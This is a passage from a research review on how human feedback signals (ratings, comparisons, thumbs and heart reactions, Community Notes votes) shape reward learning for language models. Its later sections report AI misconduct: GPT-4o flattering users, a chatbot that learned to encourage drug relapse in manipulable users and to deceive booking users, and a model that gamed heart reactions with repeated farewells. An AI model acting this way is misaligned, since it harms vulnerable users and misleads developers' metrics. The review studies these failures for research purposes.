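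Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, let people choose how many classes their rating scale had. Eight participants watched clips of simulated robots and gave 100 ratings in one or both of two tasks, using between 4 and 12 classes. We can't tell which cut-off between classes would separate a thumbs-up from a thumbs-down.

Kharyal and colleagues trained a separate reward model on each participant's ratings. Their method uses only the order of the rating classes. Robots trained with it learned faster and did better than robots trained with an older method that needs fixed boundaries between classes. This result is consistent with the idea that people rank clips in fairly stable ways but put their cut-offs in different places. The evidence is weak because the methods differ in other ways and the study had only eight participants.

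Kharyal and colleagues didn't test whether participants' cut-offs moved, since all the participants rated a fixed set of clips. In simulations, the researchers assumed that raters' classes change as the robot improves, and they cited medical research on patients who adjust their internal standards over time.

### Ratings and comparisons that disagree

*Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) reports that ratings and comparisons of language-model answers disagree about 60% of the time. Taken at face value, this would be a serious problem for the threshold model, which uses the same reward for single labels and comparisons.

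The answers came from Alpaca-7B, an early model trained to follow instructions. Some annotators rated single answers from 1 to 7, while others compared two answers to the same prompt and could call them equal. Bansal and colleagues combined three annotators' ratings of each answer and three annotators' comparisons of each pair, and checked whether the answer with the higher rating had also won the comparison. The table shows the results for 500 pairs.

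| | Compared as equal | First answer preferred | Second answer preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated equal | 13.3% | 12.4% | 15.1% |
| First answer rated higher | 8.2% | 13.1% | 7.8% |
| Second answer rated higher | 9.3% | 6.4% | 14.2% |

The ratings and comparisons matched on 40.6% of the pairs. On another 45%, one method gave a tie and the other picked a winner. Some of those ties arose because Bansal and colleagues averaged three ratings and rounded the result to a whole number. The two methods picked opposite winners on only 14.2% of the pairs.

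Excluding ties, ratings and comparisons picked the same winner about two-thirds of the time. Ordinary noise could explain the disagreement. If each method independently picked the better answer 78% of the time, they would disagree on 34% of pairs, which is the rate in the table.

Bansal and colleagues also measured how often one annotator's comparison agreed with the majority of three others. They gave half a point when only one side called a tie, and found 62.7% agreement. Scored the same way, the ratings and comparisons in the table agreed 63.1% of the time. Switching between ratings and comparisons therefore changed the verdict about as much as switching annotators did. The method may still have an effect, because two verdicts that each combine three people's judgments should agree more closely than one person agrees with a group.

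The study also can't show whether a person's ratings contradict their own comparisons. Zhao and colleagues say the same annotators did both, but Bansal and colleagues report in their appendix that 13 annotators gave ratings and another 13 made comparisons. The experts who judged paintings gave both kinds of judgement, so a researcher could test the prediction by comparing each expert's ratings with their choices.

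The closest thing to a single judge in the work of Bansal and colleagues is OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo, a language model that gave both ratings and comparisons for 42,000 pairs. When both methods produced a winner, the winners differed 38% of the time. Little of this can be random variation between runs, because the researchers set the model to choose its most likely output. Rating and comparing seem to produce different judgements for this model, at least, although a language model can also be sensitive to small changes of wording that wouldn't affect a person.

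Bansal and colleagues suggest that people attend to different qualities when they compare answers than when they rate them one at a time. In one example, annotators who compared two answers preferred the denser one and found the other dull. Annotators who rated each answer on its own marked the dense one down heavily, for its density and for not following the instructions. If this is common, no choice of threshold can reconcile the two kinds of feedback, because the reward itself depends on which kind people are asked for.

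Another of their experiments comes close to testing this. Annotators saw two answers together but rated each one from 1 to 7. For 58% of 500 pairs, the order of these ratings differed from the order of the original ratings, which were made one answer at a time. The scale was the same, so either seeing the second answer affected the ratings or ratings are noisy. Asking people to repeat the original ratings would have shown how much disagreement to expect from noise alone.

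The choice of method also affected which trained system looked better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings and another on its comparisons, then used each to pick the best of 64 Alpaca answers. When people compared these answers with those of a stronger model, the system built on comparisons raised Alpaca's win rate by 11.2 points and the system built on ratings raised it by 5.3. When people rated the answers instead, the gains were 4.3 points for the comparison system and 5.0 for the ratings system. With 553 prompts, a difference of 0.7 points could easily be chance, so the ratings don't show a clear winner. But the comparison system's lead shrank, as one would expect if the two methods reward somewhat different answers.

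The fixed-threshold and moving-threshold versions both assume that a person applies the same reward whether or not a second answer is on the screen. This study casts doubt on that assumption and supports neither version. The close agreement in the life-events experiment that Andrich discussed doesn't show that the assumption holds, because group averages can agree even if the two methods often disagree about individual pairs.

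### Feedback that depends on earlier behaviour

An experiment with a virtual dog suggests that statistical models of raters may be too simple when they assume a stable standard, as they often do. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026), for example, fits a model in which each rater of a set of summaries has one severity that applies to every summary.

In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan and colleagues asked online participants to train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without walking through green squares. They told each participant that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task and showed examples. A bad dog walked straight through the green squares, an alright dog avoided them but took a longer route than necessary, and a good dog took the shortest permitted route. After each step, the participant gave feedback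 on a slider from −50 (punishment) to 50 (praise and treats), with zero meaning "do nothing".

The dog behaved as described for two rounds. In the third round, every dog took the alright route, and the researchers compared the feedback on its first step.

| Earlier behaviour | Mean feedback | Median feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

People tended to praise a step if the dog had been doing badly and to punish the same step otherwise. In earlier studies, trainers had given less and less feedback as training went on, possibly because they were getting tired. Tiredness can't explain this result, because all the participants were judging the same step at the same point in training.

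This is the clearest evidence here for a moving threshold, but the threshold doesn't seem to equal the dog's current behaviour. If it did, participants should have been neutral towards an alright dog that took the alright route again. Instead, they gave it clearly negative feedback, at least as harsh as they gave a good dog that had got worse. Only the "bad" group differed significantly from the other two. Perhaps people hold a fairly high standard and relax it for a learner that has been doing badly.

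The same finding fits poorly with reading KTO's reference point as a claim about people. On that reading, the threshold for a prompt is the average reward of the model's own responses, so a typical response should get a thumbs-up about half the time. The participants were much less satisfied with an alright dog's typical behaviour than this would imply.

We should be careful about applying this result to feedback buttons. Different people trained the bad, alright and good dogs, so the experiment shows a difference between groups, not a change in one person's standard. The participants were also teaching, and a trainer may praise a step they know is mediocre to encourage a bad dog. Someone who presses thumbs-down on a reply may only be reporting dissatisfaction.

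If users' thresholds rise as a model improves, labels collected at different times aren't comparable. With the numbers from the split-pair example, a threshold that rises from 1 to 3 cuts approval of the same reply from 73% to 27%. A developer who pools labels from before and after the rise will underrate the newer model's replies, just as they would underrate replies judged mostly by strict annotators.

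### Criteria that change during grading

A rater can also change their mind about what makes a response good. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) calls this criteria drift. In the study, nine practitioners who had built language-model products used EvalGen, a tool that writes automatic checks for a model's outputs. They graded outputs with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and the tool looked for checks that matched their grades. In the standard task, GPT-3.5-Turbo named up to three well-known entities in a tweet and wrote a sentence about each.

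As the participants graded more outputs, they added criteria and redefined existing ones. One participant said that grading had revealed rules that weren't in the prompt. Another thought the tool should make everyone review at least 20 examples before choosing criteria. Several participants realised that they needed to change earlier grades, which suggests that those grades no longer matched their standard. Three found it hard to keep all the criteria in mind while giving a single verdict.

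This evidence suggests that raters do not apply a fixed standard, and it is especially relevant because the participants gave real thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels. But the study is small, relies mainly on what participants said as they worked, and does not measure how much the share of thumbs-up labels changed. The participants were also designing tests, so they had more reason than ordinary users to think about their criteria.

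*Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) found a similar change among domain experts and lay users who wrote criteria before and after seeing a model's outputs. Afterward, they were more inclined to add criteria about formatting and readability, while some other themes became less common. The paper raises the question of whether their standards had really changed or they were reacting to those particular outputs. This matters for training because a reaction to one batch of outputs might disappear with the next, while a lasting change would affect every later label.

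A change in criteria does more harm than a change in strictness, because it can change which response is better. A rater who decides halfway through that answers must cite a source lowers the reward of only the uncited ones. Suppose an uncited answer to a medical question has a reward of 3 and a cited one has 2.5. A new penalty of 1 for missing sources lowers the uncited answer to 2, so the cited answer now ranks higher (own example). Comparisons made before and after the change can then disagree even if the rater sees both answers at once. The grading studies therefore support the idea that a rater's standard moves, but a single moving threshold doesn't fully describe how.

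Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that a rater's emotional state could also change their judgements. They suggest that raters under prolonged strain, for instance after reading a lot of distressing material, may come to prefer responses that comfort and validate the user. The paper is an audit framework that sets out a hypothesis, five predictions and a plan for a pilot study. It reports no data from raters, so it is not yet evidence for either a fixed or a moving threshold.

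In their model, the reward of each response depends on the rater's state s, and the probability of preferring y to y′ is

σ( r(x,y | s) − r(x,y′ | s) ).

When a rater compares two responses, general harshness cancels out, as a threshold does, so the rater's state can bias the comparison only if it changes the responses' relative appeal. Both general harshness and a change in relative appeal can bias labels on single responses. In a hypothetical case where a fifth of the labels come from people whose threshold has temporarily risen by 1, a reply that would otherwise get 50% thumbs-up gets 45%.

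Collecting more labels doesn't remove a bias that many raters share. In one of Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's examples, strain affects 20% of comparisons and makes one kind of response 15 percentage points more likely to win those comparisons. This shifts the overall win rate by 3 points, however many comparisons the developer collects. Shared working conditions could also make raters' judgements correlated. With 1,000 raters in groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1 within each group, their labels would provide as much information as about 48 independent ones. These numbers are hypothetical, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that nobody has directly measured the correlation among raters who do this work.

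Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's pilot would compare three versions of Tulu 3 8B, an openly available language model, on 200 prompts to see whether their measures of comforting language work. Even a clear result would describe the model's writing and would not show what had happened to any rater. The prediction directly about raters is that their preference for validating responses grows with the time they have spent on distressing content. Testing it requires each rater's labels in the order they were given and a record of what the rater had read before, and the researchers acknowledge that such data are proprietary.

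## What deployed feedback buttons record

Chatbot users usually read the reply to their own question and move on without pressing either button, so most replies get no label. Users decide which replies they label, and two users rarely see the same one. Paid annotators, by contrast, label every response in a batch that someone else chose.

### Clicks and silence

A click depends on τ, the threshold for approving a reply, and on c, how strongly a user must feel before they bother to click. Suppose a user's impression of a reply is r − τ plus logistic noise. The user presses thumbs-up if the impression is above c, thumbs-down if it is below −c, and nothing otherwise. The table shows what happens if c = 3 (own example).

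| r − τ | Thumbs-up | Thumbs-down | No click | Thumbs-up among clicks | Thumbs-up if everyone had to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 90.5% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 11.9% | 1.8% | 86.3% | 87% | 73% |
| 2 | 26.9% | 0.7% | 72.4% | 98% | 88% |

If clicks are rare, σ(z) is close to e^z, so the log-odds of a thumbs-up among the clicks are close to 2(r − τ). A developer who discards the replies that got no click and fits an ordinary logistic curve will overestimate the differences in reward by a factor of almost two.

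This happens because the user clicks only when they feel strongly. If the user instead judges every reply good or bad, then clicks with one fixed probability after a good reply and another after a bad one, the log-odds shift by a constant. The differences between log-odds are then still correct. Middling replies get the fewest clicks in the first account, so a developer could tell the two accounts apart by having annotators judge a sample of the replies that got no click.

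Even the second, simpler account leaves the overall level of satisfaction unknown, because the log gives only two numbers and there are three unknowns (the share of users who are satisfied and the click rate of each group). Suppose 1% of replies get a thumbs-up and 2% get a thumbs-down. Half the users could be satisfied, with satisfied users clicking 2% of the time and dissatisfied users 4%. Or 80% could be satisfied, with click rates of 1.25% and 10%.

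*Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) cites a production system whose clicks suggested a quality of 34%, while a correction for selective clicking put it at 83%. For the corrected figure to be right, dissatisfied users would have to be about 9.5 times as likely to click as satisfied ones. The 83% is an estimate from an earlier document describing the method.

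Morandi and Viswanathan's tests use simulated clicks on UltraFeedback. They group conversations by topic and estimate click rates and quality for each group. Their estimates miss the true average by 22 to 33 percentage points without outside information about click rates, and by 4 to 13 with it. They say an operator can get this information from the feedback channel, but the channel shows only how often clicks arrive, which depends on quality as well as on willingness to click. The operator would need another source, such as a survey of users who didn't click.

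### Meta's Love reactions

Some buttons have no negative counterpart. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Meta's chatbot on Love reactions, the heart emoji that users can attach to a message by pressing and holding it. About 0.1% of the chatbot's messages get one.

Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because they correlated with continued use. If the share of hearts on a user's first day was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher. For the same difference in share, the odds were 5% higher for thumbs-up and 7% lower for thumbs-down. The analysis controlled for some aspects of first-day use, but people who already like the chatbot may both send more hearts and come back more often.

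The training set had one million examples, each containing up to ten turns of conversation, the latest prompt and the chatbot's response. Han and colleagues labelled a message 1 if it had a heart and 0 if it did not, and over-sampled messages with hearts so that they made up 10% of the set. They then trained a version of Llama 3 8B with binary cross-entropy (BCE) to predict the label, and called the resulting reward model P[Love].

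A zero does not necessarily mean that the user disliked the message. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) makes this point about users who copy text from a reply. A satisfied user may not copy anything, and people copy good answers to factual questions much more often than good replies in casual conversation. Similarly, P[Love] learns both how much users like a message and whether it is the kind of message people send hearts to.

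P[Love] scores a message that received a heart above one that did not 85% of the time. This is limited evidence that it measures quality, because the two messages usually come from different conversations, and a model could do fairly well by recognising friendly chats. Han and colleagues found hearts concentrated in emotional conversations, recommendations and personal writing, often at the end of a conversation. P[Love] was poor at telling factual responses from false ones.

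It was much better at predicting hearts. Across ten versions of the chatbot, its average score on a fixed set of 10,000 prompts had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in the Love rate when Meta tested each version on users.

P[Love] also gave low scores to valid refusals, because users rarely send a heart to a chatbot that has declined their request. Han and colleagues tried to remove such examples with a small safety classifier, but this barely reduced the bias, so they left the data mostly unfiltered and relied on a separate safety reward during reinforcement learning. A prompt-specific threshold can't explain this bias, because it would lower the scores of the refusal and the harmful answer equally. The bias arises instead because a user who asked for something harmful values the refusal less than the developer does.

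Han and colleagues trained the chatbot, a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, on a combination of P[Love] and rewards for helpfulness and safety. They kept the weight on helpfulness at 0.7 and the weight on safety at 0.3, and varied the weight on P[Love]. They then randomly assigned users to one of the three resulting models, with at least a million prompts for each.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
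|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on P[Love] | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in Love rate | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Hearts rose from about 1,000 per million prompts to 1,097 and 1,280. The increase to 1,280 is very unlikely to be chance. The increase to 1,097 (p = 0.034) is less certain because the calculation treats every prompt as independent, although one user can send many prompts and hearts.

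Han and colleagues report that helpfulness fell by 4% for the moderate model and 16% for the aggressive one. But the helpfulness model learned from comparisons, so the zero point of its scores is arbitrary and these percentages have no clear meaning. The difference of 0.25 between the scores of the baseline and the aggressive model is easier to interpret. If it were the same on every prompt, the aggressive model's responses would win about 44% of comparisons with the baseline's.

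The trained models became more cheerful and asked about half as many follow-up questions. The aggressive model sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who was still typing. In the training data, messages with "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get a heart, probably because people send hearts when a pleasant conversation ends. The model learned to say goodbye even without a pleasant conversation first. The extra farewells can't explain much of the 28% increase. Even if they still got hearts at twice the average rate, they would add only about 2%, so most of the gain must have come from something else, such as the warmer tone.

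Han and colleagues also tested whether a model trained on separate labels can rank two responses to the same prompt. They randomly kept one response from each pair in Anthropic's Helpful dataset and labelled it 1 if it had won and 0 if it had lost. A reward model trained on these labels with BCE was 3% less accurate at predicting people's choices than one trained on full pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss, and the gap shrank as the training data grew. This result is encouraging for learning from unpaired data, but the labels still came from comparisons, as they did in the KTO runs with one response per prompt.

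### Over-sampling and the intercept

Raising the share of hearts from 0.1% to 10% sounds like a serious distortion, but it only shifts the intercept of a logistic model, as discarding half of the thumbs-down records did in the earlier example. Suppose a developer keeps a share a of the positive examples and a share b of the negative ones, choosing at random within each group. For any reply, the odds of a positive label in the training set are a/b times the original odds. Taking logarithms gives

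log-odds in the training set = original log-odds + log(a/b).

The constant is the same for every reply, so the differences between replies don't change. (With a finite sample or a model too simple to fit the data, the fitted differences can still change a little.)

For the Love data, over-sampling changes the odds from 1 to 999 to 1 to 9, a factor of 111. This adds 4.71 to every log-odds and lowers the apparent threshold by the same amount. A reply with a 0.1% chance of a heart gets a predicted chance of 10%, and one with a 1% chance gets 53%. A developer can recover the real probabilities by subtracting 4.71 from the predicted log-odds.

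Han and colleagues didn't need this correction to choose between responses. Their training method sampled four responses to a prompt and selected the one with the best score, and adding a constant to all four scores doesn't change which is best.

The sampling rate would have mattered if training had used KTO with equal weights on both labels, because KTO pushes a reply up only if more than half of its labels are positive. A reply would need a heart from over 50% of users on the original data, but from only 0.9% after over-sampling, so the developer's choice of sampling rate would set the standard for replies.

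A sampling rate that differs between prompts shifts the log-odds for each prompt by a different constant. Suppose users give hearts to 0.5% of replies in companionship chats and 0.01% of replies about code, and a developer resamples the data to raise both shares to 10% (own example). The log-odds rise by 3.1 for companionship and 7.0 for code, so code replies gain 3.9 relative to companionship replies. As with thresholds that differ between prompts, a separate reward model can still rank replies to the same prompt, but no single reward shift fits both kinds of prompt.

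The developer knows these sampling rates and can correct for them. Users create similar differences by clicking more readily in some conversations than in others, but nobody records how likely each user was to click. If that likelihood also depends on the reply, as with the farewells, even the ranking of replies to one prompt can be wrong.

Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), another group at Meta, made only limited use of such data in *CharacterFlywheel*, which describes models they developed for AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They trained classifiers to predict several user reactions, including hearts, thumbs-up and thumbs-down, but found the data noisy even after extensive filtering. Their main reward therefore came from comparisons by trained annotators, whose quality and composition they could control more closely.

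Nie and colleagues call the effective use of user reactions in reinforcement learning an open research question. They used only two of the predictions, the chance of a thumbs-up and the chance that the user would continue the conversation, to select responses for further training. Selecting this way can be safer among responses to the same prompt, because differences in click rates between prompts then cancel out.

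### The GPT-4o rollback

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

A longer account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), says the update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT. OpenAI believed that the update's changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It also said that user feedback can favour agreeable responses and had probably amplified the problem.

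Thumbs data also helped OpenAI decide whether to release the model. Before launch, the company tests a new version on a small number of users and looks at thumbs, side-by-side preferences and usage. For this model the results looked good, but some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway. If users give flattering answers a thumbs-up, a test that counts thumbs-up will not reveal the problem.

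The account shows that OpenAI used thumbs data as a training reward in a widely used product and came to think this had probably contributed to a failure. How much the thumbs contributed is unclear from the account, because the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and it published no results from training without the thumbs signal.

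The account also doesn't show that thresholds are the cause. Users may like agreeable replies more, which would be a difference in reward. Flattery might also put people in a generous mood, or make satisfied users more willing to click. Collecting comparisons instead of thumbs would remove the effect of a user's general leniency, but it wouldn't help if people choose the flattering reply when they see both.

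Some evidence suggests that people like such replies. *AI's a suck up* (2026), a news report from the radio station KIOS, describes a study in *Science* by Myra Cheng and colleagues. When a Reddit community had judged someone to be in the wrong, 11 AI models sided with that person 51% of the time. The researchers then had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their lives with either an affirming or a non-affirming AI. People trusted and preferred the affirming kind, although it made them less willing to apologise. The study didn't use thumbs data, so it can't show what happened in GPT-4o's training, but given its findings, a difference in reward is a plausible explanation.

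### Training on simulated users

Harmful feedback can come from a minority of users. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) used KTO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. After each round, they collected new conversations with the updated model, labelled those with especially positive or negative feedback, and trained again. This resembles a service where only users with strong feelings click the buttons.

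In one setting, users asked a therapy chatbot about something harmful they wanted to do, such as returning to drug use. Williams and colleagues made some users "gameable", meaning that the chatbot could win their approval by behaving harmfully. Users' descriptions of themselves contained hints about whether they were gameable. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while giving the others appropriate advice.

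An average approval rate would hardly reveal harmful encouragement given to gameable users. In a made-up example, such encouragement raises approval among these users from 20% to 90%. If they make up 2% of all users, overall approval rises by only 1.4 percentage points.

Gameable users give the harmful reply a higher reward than careful advice, which leniency alone would not explain. A user with a low threshold for everything would approve of careful advice too, giving the model no special reason to prefer harmful advice. Estimating everyone's threshold would therefore not solve the problem. In this setting, the model can also use the prompt to identify users who are likely to be gameable, so it can get their approval without losing anyone else's.

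The remedies had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety data did little to improve the therapy chatbot, even when it made up as much as 75% of the training data. Filtering out conversations that another language model classified as harmful often helped, but it sometimes led to subtler manipulation. For example, a booking assistant stopped telling users that a failed booking had succeeded and instead tried to talk them out of booking. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed little change in the harmful models.

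The experiment shows what training can do with such feedback, but it does not measure how common the feedback is. A language model produced all the ratings, and Williams and colleagues tested the small minority of gameable users only in the therapy setting. They argue that a few real users probably do reward harmful replies, which seems likely, but they chose the 2% figure rather than measuring it.

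### Community Notes and the leniency of raters

Community Notes, run by X (formerly Twitter), uses ordinary votes to estimate how lenient each rater is. Contributors write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other contributors rate the notes as helpful or not. The program began as Birdwatch, and Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues published its algorithm in *Birdwatch* (2022). X still makes the code and data public.

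The algorithm predicts user u's rating of note n, where 1 means helpful and 0 means unhelpful, as

μ + i_u + i_n + f_u · f_n.

Here μ is the overall tendency to rate notes as helpful, i_u is the rater's leniency and i_n is the helpfulness of the note. The product f_u · f_n represents how well the note fits the rater's viewpoint. In terms of the threshold model, i_u corresponds to −τ_a and i_n to the reward, while the product allows for differences in taste.

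The algorithm finds these numbers by minimising the squared error of its predictions, plus penalties that keep the numbers small. The penalty on the intercepts is five times the penalty on the viewpoint terms, so the algorithm explains ratings by viewpoint as far as it can before it attributes them to the note's helpfulness. In the 2022 version, X showed a note publicly if i_n was at least 0.40, which required raters with different viewpoints to find it helpful.

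Because the formula has no logistic curve, leniency adds the same amount to every predicted rating, even when the prediction is already near 1. The formula can still correct for who rated what. In the earlier example, strict people mostly judged the better reply, which got 41% approval while the worse reply got 73%. If we fit this kind of additive model with one intercept for strict people and one for lenient people, but no viewpoint terms or penalties, the better reply comes out 11 percentage points ahead.

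Community Notes also treats silence differently from P[Love]. If a contributor doesn't rate a note, the entry is missing instead of 0. This avoids counting silence as disapproval, but ratings are still selective. Wojcik and colleagues report that people mostly rate notes they come across while using Twitter, and they cite evidence that contributors tend to choose notes from the opposing political side.

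One intercept per rater leaves out other differences between raters. In *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026) multiply a note's helpfulness by a slope for each rater, which measures how closely that rater's votes follow helpfulness. This slope is like α_a in the more general threshold model. In 45 million ratings of 365,000 notes, they found stable differences between raters' slopes. On notes with many ratings, their version needed 26–40% fewer ratings to match the accuracy of the standard model. Accuracy on the real data can't mean agreement with the truth, because there is no independent record of which notes are helpful.

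Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested the Community Notes algorithm on simulated ratings, where they knew which notes were helpful, and it failed to publish a substantial fraction of the helpful ones (*Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*). Estimating raters' leniency therefore doesn't guarantee good decisions, especially if the system also requires agreement between people with different views.

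The Community Notes method depends on many people rating the same notes. After Wojcik and colleagues removed notes with fewer than 5 ratings and raters with fewer than 10, the remaining notes had an average of 18 ratings each, and the remaining raters had given an average of 38. A private chatbot reply usually has at most one rating, from the person who asked the question. A developer could fit an intercept for each user, but only a reward model's estimates of which replies are similar would connect one user's ratings with another's. A chatbot service would have to show the same replies to many people to get the overlap that Community Notes has, for example by asking volunteers to rate a shared set.
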